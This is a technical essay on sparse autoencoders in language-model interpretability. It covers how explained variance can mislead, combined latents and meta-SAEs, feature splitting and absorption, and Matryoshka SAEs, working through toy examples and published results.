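Explained variance can almost completely hide the structure that a dictionary leaves out. In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values on a few tokens, largely regardless of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so they score high even if they reconstruct the other directions poorly. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Those directions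 hold only about 0.11% of the total variance, so the unexplained third is only about 0.04% of the total.

In the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active latents did not explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Excluding that direction has a smaller effect in Gemma Scope 2, where it raises the unexplained share to about 2.1 times the reported figure.

### What a claim of completeness would require

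To claim that a dictionary is complete, researchers would need a list of what it should contain that doesn't come from another SAE. Lists of boroughs or chemical elements meet that condition, but they only cover concepts that people have named. The model may not have a feature for each one, and it may have features that nobody has named. Researchers have a better list for models trained on board games, because they know which facts about the board matter. With synthetic data, the list is exact because researchers build the features into the data, but an SAE that recovers those features may still fail on a language model.

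The claim would also have to specify the inputs, including which tokens count. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out only the first token in Llama 3.1 8B cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The sample must also be large enough for the rarest features that the claim covers. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activation vectors, which suits their purpose, but a random sample of that size has a 98% chance of containing no instance of a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. A credible claim would therefore include a minimum frequency for the features it covers.

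Researchers would then need to show that the remaining error has no important structure. They could try to predict it from the activations, train another SAE on it, and report explained variance separately for the directions outside any dominant one. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues examined fail such tests. Passing them would be only partial evidence of completeness, because each test detects only a particular kind of structure.

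Finally, the model should behave as before when reconstructions replace its activations. The usual score is 100% if the model predicts text as well as it did originally, and 0% if it does no better than when researchers set the layer's activations to zero. Across the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, this score rises from 91.5% to 98.0%. The two scores drop to 87.6% and 97.0% if the baseline instead replaces the activations with their average, because this damages the model less than setting them to zero.

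A larger dictionary can do worse on this check. He et al. found that on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, a dictionary of about 65,000 latents restored the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000 at the same L0. They suggest that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces.

Researchers can also train SAEs to do well on the behavioural check. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their SAEs to keep the model's output probabilities close to the originals, so that the latents would reflect what matters for the model's predictions. A good score is then weaker evidence of completeness, because training optimised the quantity the check measures. The score is also an average, like mean squared error, so it gives little weight to rare features. To test for a missing deception feature, researchers would have to repeat the check on inputs where the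 model deceives.

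## Irreducibility: latents that combine simpler ones

A dictionary can leave nothing out and still have latents that divide into simpler ones, as some latents in the stitching experiments seem to. Leask and colleagues use an example with coloured shapes to explain why training would produce such latents.

### Why sparsity rewards combinations

Suppose a model represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and every input shows one shape in one colour. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and one for each shape has six latents, two of which fire on each input. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", has nine latents, only one of which fires on each input.

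If blue and square have perpendicular unit directions b and s, and both are present with strength 1, then x = b + s. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs x with two activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary has a "blue square" latent with unit direction (b + s)/√2, which reconstructs x with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the nine-latent dictionary has half the L0 and a 29% lower L1 penalty for x, so training favours it even though six features generated the data.

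The "blue square" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both blue and square. That is just above the 0.7 threshold for the GPT-2 dictionaries, so stitching would link it to both.

With *n* attributes that each take *v* values, separate latents number *nv*, with *n* active. Fully combined latents number *v* to the power *n*, with one active, and the L1 penalty falls from *n* to √*n*:

| Attributes | Values of each | Separate latents | Combined latents | L1 penalty, separate | L1 penalty, combined |
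|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 | 5 | 2.24 |

Giving each combination of three colours and three shapes its own latent takes nine latents instead of six, and each input then activates one latent instead of two. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same saving per input takes 100 latents instead of 20. A small SAE should therefore combine attributes that have few values, or only the most common pairs, and a larger one can include more combinations.

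The saving also depends on the two features keeping the same proportions. If blue has strength 1 and square only 0.5, the "blue square" latent can at best reconstruct both at 0.75, which leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained. A dictionary with separate latents can reconstruct any proportions exactly.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their limit on active latents can also favour combined latents. If *k* is 1, the six-latent dictionary can reconstruct only the colour or the shape, while the nine-latent one reconstructs both. If *k* is 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so combining latents does not lower the loss. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a related effect for correlated features in BatchTopK SAEs. When L0 is too low, the SAE mixes these features because doing so improves reconstruction. When L0 is too high, it reaches degenerate solutions that also mix them.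 The paper proposes a way to find the correct L0, which works in toy models, and concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If that is right, a better choice of L0 would remove some of the combinations in existing dictionaries.

### Toy models with known features

*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argued that the L1 penalty could make SAEs learn common combinations of features instead of individual ones. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two sets of features, {x₁, x₂} and {y₁, y₂}. Each input contained one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally likely. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, placing x₁ opposite x₂ and y₁ opposite y₂. The SAEs had to reconstruct these two-dimensional activations.

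Most of the latents pointed along the diagonals, which represent pairs such as x₂ with y₁. In the first data set, the two features in a pair always had equal strength. Only one of five SAEs with the same settings learned any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Anders and colleagues also tried a remedy Till had proposed, a penalty on cosine similarity between latents, but it didn't help because the four diagonals are just as far apart as the four original directions.

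Commenters objected that the SAEs had done nothing wrong. In the first data set, equal strengths put every activation on a diagonal, so the diagonals describe the data better than the axes the researchers had in mind. Anders conceded that the SAE "isn't really learning" composed features there.

The second data set is a better test of the L1 penalty. Its activations fill a square evenly, and nearly every input needs two active latents whether the SAE uses the original axes or the diagonals. L0 is therefore about the same for both, but the L1 penalty is lower for the diagonals. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the original axes and √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, for the diagonals. The lower penalty is more likely to explain the result than principal components along the diagonals, which one commenter proposed, because an evenly filled square has the same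 variance in every direction.

In a third experiment, where 75% of inputs contained just one feature, the SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. If the network stores the features as before and their strengths are independent, the penalty is now lower for the original axes (0.63 against 0.77). This holds once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. The remaining failures therefore seem to come from training getting stuck. Till suspected the same of some SAEs in the first experiment that missed the solution with the lowest loss.

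Two sets of two features are also a special case, because there are as many pairs as features. With *N* features in each set, there are *N*² pairs but only 2*N* features, so as *N* grows, each pair becomes rarer relative to the features in it. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the original features when *N* is large. Their experiments show that an L1 penalty can favour combinations, but provide little evidence of how often it does so in a language model.

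### Combinations that the model makes

A latent for "blue square" may also exist because the model has a direction for it. If a model only added together separate directions for colours and shapes, a picture of a blue square and a red circle would have the same representation as one of a blue circle and a red square. A model that tells them apart needs some way to bind each colour to its shape.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which networks might do this. One multiplies the two feature vectors and projects the result back into activation space:

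r = π(x·yᵀ) = Σ aᵢ·bⱼ·π(vᵢ·vⱼᵀ)

Here x and y are the two things to bind, a and b are the strengths of their features, the v's are feature directions, and π is the projection. With *m* features, the sum can contain *m*² different directions, one for each ordered pair. Wattenberg and Viégas predict that this would fill dictionaries with narrow versions of the same concept, some too rare for an SAE to find. They hope researchers could recover the simple features by "factoring" the combined ones.

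Leask and colleagues cite this paper for the prediction that the sparsity penalty produces combined latents, but its argument is about how networks might bind features, which affects whether a combined latent is reducible. If a network adds features, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain the blue direction. If it multiplies them with a random projection, the two would be nearly perpendicular, and "blue square" would not be a sum of blue and square. A search for additive parts would then find none, even though a latent for "blue square" would match something in the model.

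Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. They point out that the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in text about poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Such latents could result from either mechanism. A later toy study, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), examined a transformer that represents the order of two items by the relative strengths of their features. How strongly some SAE latents fired reflected this order, so a list of the inputs on which a latent fires can fail to show how the model combines features.

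### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the dictionary's decoder directions instead of on activation vectors. They call this second SAE a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. In the example with coloured shapes, six meta-latents could rebuild all nine combined directions exactly, since (b + s)/√2 = 0.71·b + 0.71·s.

The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 Small dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction, so the average meta-latent helped to reconstruct about 85 directions. Because there were far fewer meta-latents than directions, the meta-SAE couldn't give each direction its own meta-latent and had to learn components that many directions share.

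The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, and many of its decompositions are easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein divides into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby divides into sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues. A latent for the Android operating system divides into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

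Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. The model first explained each latent based on text that activates it, and each meta-latent based on what the latents that activate it have in common. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

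The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents). When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often compositions of latents in smaller ones. The research group EleutherAI interprets the result as a sign that SAE features can be "somewhat arbitrary".

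### From a sparse reconstruction to a divisible latent

Concluding that the Einstein latent isn't atomic requires three premises. A combination of a few other directions must closely approximate the latent's direction. The model must represent the concepts those directions stand for as separate features. And the latent's direction must contain the other directions because those features are present when the latent fires, since related concepts could also have similar directions for other reasons.

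The reconstruction explains 55% of the variance, which is far better than chance but leaves a lot out. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Training would raise that figure, though probably not tenfold. The decoder directions therefore share much structure, and this SAE's dictionary is not a list of unrelated atoms. However, if the mean of the decoder directions is close to zero, 55% of the variance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.74 between a typical latent and its reconstruction, only a little above the 0.7 threshold for a match.

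The missing 45% may be error, or it may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. In that case, the latent would still be a combination, but one of its parts would be a unit for Einstein himself that the meta-SAE hasn't found.

A latent can be perfectly reconstructed from other latents without being a combination of simpler ones. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The direction for Tuesday is then exactly a weighted sum of the directions for Monday and Wednesday, with both weights about 0.80. Tuesday still isn't made of Monday and Wednesday, since the sum is exact only because the three directions lie in the same plane.

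Combined latents can also reconstruct simpler ones. With coloured shapes, the sum of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" points mostly towards blue, since the three shapes partly average out. These three latents account for 75% of the blue direction, more than the meta-SAE achieves on average for GPT-2. By that standard, "blue" would be a composition of the three. Dictionary size favours treating the colours and shapes as the components instead, because six simple directions reconstruct all nine combined ones exactly.

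Meta-latents resemble the latents of smaller SAEs. This shows that an SAE can learn similar directions from the model's activations, so they aren't just a product of training on decoder directions. But it is weaker evidence that the model has a separate feature for each of these directions. A small SAE may represent several related concepts by something close to their average, and a meta-SAE may do the same with their decoder directions. The two would then agree on a broad direction even if the model had no separate feature for it.

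The parts also depend on the meta-SAE's settings. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every direction and find no combinations. With fewer, it weights each latent equally, however often the latent fires, so a word with many latents, such as "the", strongly influences which parts it learns. Meta-latents may themselves be divisible, because a sparsity constraint can reward combinations in the second SAE as it did in the first.

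The matching test gives little evidence about what the model uses. Its wrong answers come from random latents, so GPT-4o-mini can often find the right one from the general topic alone. A harder test would ask it to tell Einstein from other physicists. The test is also partly circular, because the explanation of a meta-latent draws on the explanations of all its latents, including the one that GPT-4o-mini has to identify. Finally, a meta-latent can be related to a latent's topic without being a component of that latent. For example, Californian cities may appear in the Android decomposition because articles about phones often mention technology companies based there.

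### Training against decomposable latents

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together so that the main SAE avoids directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild. For a decoder direction d with reconstruction d̂, the penalty is

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²)

The main SAE's loss includes the average of p over all latents, multiplied by a weight λ₂. If σ² is 1 and d has length 1, p is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0.37 if the meta-SAE recovers nothing. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE fixed, and five steps for the meta-SAE on the new directions.

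The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. Levinson tried nine settings and chose λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1. Co-occurrence between latents was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary SAE, and reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A control with the same joint training but no penalty had no systematic effect.

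Levinson also had a language model describe each latent and use the description to tell real examples from altered ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 with the new SAE. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the new SAE scored higher in only 51.6% of matched pairs.

Co-occurrence is a doubtful measure of whether latents are atomic. Levinson uses the average absolute value of φ, the correlation between whether one latent fires and whether another does. In the example with coloured shapes, the nine combined latents average 0.125 if all combinations are equally common. The six separate latents average 0.2, because two colours never occur together. If coloured shapes appear in only 1% of inputs, the combined latents average about 0.001 and the separate ones about 0.2, since colour and shape latents now tend to fire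 on the same inputs. Splitting "blue square" into its parts would thus increase co-occurrence.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Levinson's baseline SAE has an average φ of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs average about 0.00215, with very little variation between them. If these measurements are comparable, the new SAE, at about 0.00210, is only about 2% below the average of those four.

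A stronger penalty gives worse results. Levinson writes that the effect grows monotonically with λ₂, but at λ₂ = 1 co-occurrence rose by 2.6% to 3.8% and reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to too strong a penalty pushing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. The days of the week pose the same problem, since the penalty doesn't distinguish a combination from a group of related features.

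The case studies show that the penalty can separate a word's meanings, but they don't show that it breaks compositions into their parts. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new SAE had separate latents for its uses in "too hot" and "me too". The latent for "let" similarly split into three, one for each use. In Gemma 2 9B, the latent for "cookies" split into one for baked cookies and one for browser cookies. In each case, the new latents were narrower than the one they replaced. Breaking up a latent for "blue square" would instead give broader latents, one for everything blue and one for everything square.

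The results for Gemma 2 9B are preliminary. With the same settings, the description score rose by 8.6% on about 1,000 latents, but the effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed, and the SAEs in that comparison had not finished training. Levinson studied only one layer in each model and did not vary the size of the meta-SAE.

### What would settle the matter for one latent

For a latent such as "blue square", researchers could start with inputs in which the suspected parts occur separately. Let A stand for the model's average activation on a type of input. If the model simply adds colour and shape, then

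A(blue square) − A(blue circle) = A(red square) − A(red circle)

because both sides equal the difference between square and circle. A consistent gap between the two sides would mean that the layer also represents something about the combination itself. Researchers would have to find the directions for blue and square from labelled examples instead of a second SAE, so that the parts don't depend on the settings of a meta-SAE.

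The test is harder for Einstein because ordinary text almost never describes an Einstein who is not German or not a scientist. Researchers would have to write passages that do, and these might have no effect on a small model. If one property always implies another in the data, a single latent for both may be the sparsest description regardless of what the model does. This problem is closely related to feature absorption.

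Interventions could then show whether the model uses the parts. If the Einstein latent contains a "German" component, removing that component should weaken predictions about Germany and leave those about physics mostly intact. Removing a random direction of the same size should not have this selective effect. Researchers could also subtract all the known parts from the latent. If what remains still makes the model predict things specific to Einstein, the list of parts is incomplete.

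## General and specific features: splitting and absorption

Blue circles and red squares can show that a "blue square" latent combines two features. Only half of this test is possible for "dog" and "animal", because some animals aren't dogs but every dog is an animal. A dictionary could have one latent for all animals, one for each kind of animal, or both. If the kinds are the model's basic features, an "animal" latent only groups them. If "animal" is basic, a "dog" latent combines it with whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. If the model uses both "animal" and the individual kinds, a canonical set needs both, even though the direction of the "dog" latent may contain the "animal" direction.

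### From one base64 latent to three

The original example of feature splitting concerns base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three fires on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text.

If, as conjectured, larger dictionaries approach the true features, the three narrow latents are closer to the model's own units. But "base64" may also be a true feature, and we can't tell from the split alone which reading is correct.

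Splitting can also remove a general latent that the model may need. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Each of the three still contains the direction for punctuation, but no latent fires on punctuation in general. In other cases the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call feature absorption. They trace it to pairs of features in which one, the child, occurs only when the other, the parent, does.

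### Why the loss rewards a silent parent

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a unit vector s, and whatever is specific to the word "short" with a perpendicular unit vector t. If we ignore what is specific to other words, the activation is s + t on "short" and s on other words that start with S. An obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both latents fire on "short".

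Chanin and colleagues compare this dictionary with a family of others, set by a number δ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent ("starts with S") | s − δ·t | s |
| Child ("short") | t | t + δ·s |

On other S words, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent is silent, so the reconstruction is s. On "short", the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

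(1 − δ)·s + (t + δ·s) = s + t

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ. When δ is 0, each latent matches one feature. When δ is 1, the parent latent does not activate on "short", and the child latent adds the "starts with S" direction instead.

The sparsity penalty favours the second solution. If both features are present in a share *p* of the inputs and only the parent in a share *q*, the average L1 penalty is *p*(2 − δ) + *q*, which falls as δ rises. This formula overstates the saving for SAEs with decoder directions of fixed length, because t + δ·s gets longer as δ rises. If its length has to stay at 1, the child latent must fire more strongly, at √(1 + δ²). The penalty on "short" still falls:

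| δ | Parent latent | Child latent | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tokens start with S, and five of these are "short". Full absorption by a "short" latent cuts the two latents' total activations on these tokens from 105 to 100 without adding any error. If the dictionary had latents for ten S words, each as common as "short", full absorption would cut the total from 150 to 100, and the "starts with S" latent would fire on only half of the tokens that start with S.

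Combining independent features, such as colours and shapes, takes extra latents, whereas absorption uses latents the dictionary already has, such as the one for "short". Larger dictionaries have more latents for specific words, so they offer more opportunities for absorption.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on an SAE with four latents, trained on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption in a slightly larger toy model.

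Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature varied in strength, the child latent couldn't always supply the right amount of it, and the parent latent made up some of the difference. With the child feature at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent feature had strength 1, at 0.12 when it had strength 0.9, and not at all when it had strength 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. When this was true of 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1 when the parent occurred alone.

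### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a task with a known answer for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few example words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations at the new word. They compared each probe with the most similar latent in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

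No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the latents rarely fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. At high L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more with the wrong letter.

In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". A separate latent, 1085, fires on "short" and its variants instead. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

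Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it. The model was therefore using the latent's "starts with S" component to name the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with a given letter. A token counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the SAE's main latents for the letter activate, and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer. That latent must also point at least slightly in the probe's direction.

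They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with lower L0. Bussmann and colleagues later reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40.

The measure probably underestimates absorption in this task, because it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction or the parent latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it answers. But first letters may be an extreme case, since every word that starts with S could have its own latent, and many general concepts don't divide so neatly into specific ones.

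### What absorption does to comparisons between dictionaries

Absorption is a problem for uniqueness too, because the words that a "starts with S" latent misses depend on which specific latents the dictionary has. Comparing decoder directions can hide this difference, because in the derivation above the parent's decoder direction is s for every value of δ. A latent that misses half of all S words therefore has a cosine similarity of 1 with one that misses none. The stitching experiments matched latents by decoder direction, so they could have paired latents that fire on different inputs.

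Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that latents from two SAEs can have identical decoder directions yet never fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly. They propose comparing dictionaries with a plan that distributes each latent's energy (its average squared activation) among the latents of the other dictionary.

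In their idealised model of absorption, the plan assigns the absorbed share of the general latent's energy to the specific latent. For "short", that share would be 5%. In their model of splitting, a latent that splits evenly into three has an activation similarity of only 0.58 with each new latent, although all four have the same decoder direction.

### When the children disappear instead

A strong sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect and remove the specific latents. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) also uses the term "absorption" for this opposite effect, in which apple, banana and pear collapse into one direction for fruit.

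Suppose *k* children of one parent are present, and using only the parent's latent leaves a squared error of α² for each child. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the loss is λ + *k*α² with the parent's latent alone and *k*λ with a separate latent for each child. The parent's latent gives the lower loss when λ exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1), a boundary that Zhang and colleagues derive. If α is 1, the boundary is 2 for two children and about 1.1 for ten. Whether the parent's latent or the children's latents minimise the loss therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

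Training may also fail to find the solution with the lowest loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 SAEs on 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The features were grouped into 128 pairs, and the number of pairs made up of a parent and a child varied. Theory for two such features predicts that the lowest-loss solution merges them. None of the SAEs merged a pair, and none recovered all the features. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but most latents pointed well away from any true feature. In the SAEs with 256 latents, the average input contained only four to eight features but activated 75 to 123 latents.

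The same failure occurred when no feature implied another, so the experiment provides little evidence about absorption in particular. The argument for absorption also applies to a sparse code, which these SAEs never learned. Plascencia's result is a reason not to rely on an SAE's loss function alone to infer what it has learned. The stronger evidence for absorption comes from experiments on language models, where Chanin and colleagues observed it directly.

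### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and sets several cut-off points. The latents before each cut-off must reconstruct the input by themselves:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the latents before the first cut-off, and x̂ₙ uses the whole dictionary. The main experiment used cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

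Suppose the parent latent, "starts with S", comes before the first cut-off and the child latent, "short", comes after it. If the parent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs s and has a squared error of 1. If the parent is silent, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. Absorption now adds error in every nested dictionary that contains the parent but not the child. This penalty disappears if both latents lie between the same two cut-offs, because every nested dictionary then contains both or neither.

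The change greatly reduced absorption on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer. At higher L0, replacing the activations with the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions about as much with either design. The Matryoshka latents also shared less structure. In a separate comparison of dictionaries with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

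Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-words latent that still fired on "Lily". On models trained on chess and Othello, however, the Matryoshka design had no clear advantage in recovering known features of the board.

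A test on synthetic data supports the main result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of them arranged in trees where a child feature can occur only with its parent. Matryoshka SAEs had the latents that best matched the known features among the five SAE designs compared, despite their poor explained variance. No design recovered the features perfectly.

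*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes another design, the matching-pursuit SAE, for hierarchical features. This SAE chooses one latent at a time and subtracts that latent's contribution before choosing the next, so a general latent could explain part of the input and a specific latent could explain the rest. But in the synthetic test, it improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features.

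Matryoshka training still doesn't produce a canonical dictionary. The researcher chooses the cut-offs, and this choice influences which features count as general. Using three groups of latents instead of five increased absorption but improved the model's predictions. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions and the interpretability scores worse. The smallest nested dictionary may also merge correlated features, as ordinary dictionaries do when they are too small. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

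### Which level counts as a unit

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption result from the training objective and aren't fundamental limits of SAEs. The evidence supports this conclusion for absorption. The model uses the feature "starts with S" when it processes "short", so a latent for that feature that doesn't activate on "short" is making an error, and training with a different loss mostly corrects it.

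In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". They regard this kind of splitting as potentially harmless, since some tasks require the distinction and others require only the letter.

An SAE can replace a general latent with specific ones even if the model uses both levels, so splitting doesn't show that the general feature is reducible. Under some conditions, the lost general latent returns in a still larger dictionary. A specific latent is reducible if its direction contains the general latent's direction. For example, a latent with the direction s + t divides into s, for "starts with S", and t, for whatever is specific to "short". Nothing in this example suggests that t divides further. On this view, the units are s and t, and t is not the whole concept of "short".

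The formal definition of irreducibility by Engels, Michaud and colleagues leads to the same conclusion in simple cases. If the parent's strength doesn't depend on whether the child is present, the two strengths are independent on inputs where the parent occurs, so the plane spanned by the two features is reducible to separate features. But a model might represent "golden retriever" more strongly whenever it represents "dog" more strongly, which *SynthSAEBench* includes as an option. The strengths would then be dependent, and separating the features would be harder to justify.

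A criterion that accepts both general and specific features could require the general (parent) latent to fire whenever the specific (child) latent does, and the child's direction to exclude the parent's. Each should also have its own effect on the model. For example, removing "starts with S" should change the first letter the model gives for "short" without changing what it predicts from the word's meaning, and removing the part specific to "short" should do the reverse.

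The first requirement is too weak on its own. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that it tends to select very frequent latents as parents of many others. For example, if a latent fires on 99% of tokens, and an unrelated latent fires on only ten, there is a 90% chance that the first fires on all ten.

Even with all these requirements, the activations may not determine the parent's direction. Suppose every input about an animal concerns exactly one kind, such as a dog or a cat, and its activation is a + c, where a is the direction for "animal" and c is the direction for the kind. Adding any vector v to a and subtracting it from every c leaves all the activations unchanged. If v is the part specific to dogs, the "animal" latent becomes the full direction for a dog, and the "cat" latent becomes the difference between cats and dogs. This description is sparser, because dogs now need only one latent.

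Inputs that mention animals without naming a kind could resolve the ambiguity, because their activations would show the parent's direction alone. No such inputs exist for first letters, since every word that starts with S is a particular word. Researchers would instead have to find out which direction the later layers use, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

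## Irreducible features with more than one dimension

A property such as "starts with S" can have its own direction, even when the data alone don't determine it. Other properties may not fit along one direction. For example, the days of the week repeat in a cycle, and if a model places them around a circle, identifying the day takes two coordinates. Engels and colleagues ask when such a group of coordinates is a single feature and when it is several.

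### Two ways for a feature to split

Their definition treats a feature f as a list of numbers that the model computes on some inputs, and calls the feature active on those inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c divide its numbers into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

R·f + c = (a, b)

Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

Mixture: p(a, b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b)

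All probabilities are over the inputs on which the feature is active. Under the first condition, a and b are statistically independent. Under the second, b is zero on a share *w* of the inputs (δ puts all its probability at zero), and q describes the rest. Engels and colleagues also require that a and b never be active together.

Latitude and longitude are separable if places are spread evenly over a rectangle. Dog breeds can form a mixture. Suppose a model represents beagles, poodles and corgis as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and all three are equally common. Let *a* be the first two numbers and *b* the third. Then *b* is zero for beagles and poodles, and *a* is zero for corgis, so the feature is a mixture with *w* = 2/3, the share of beagles and poodles.

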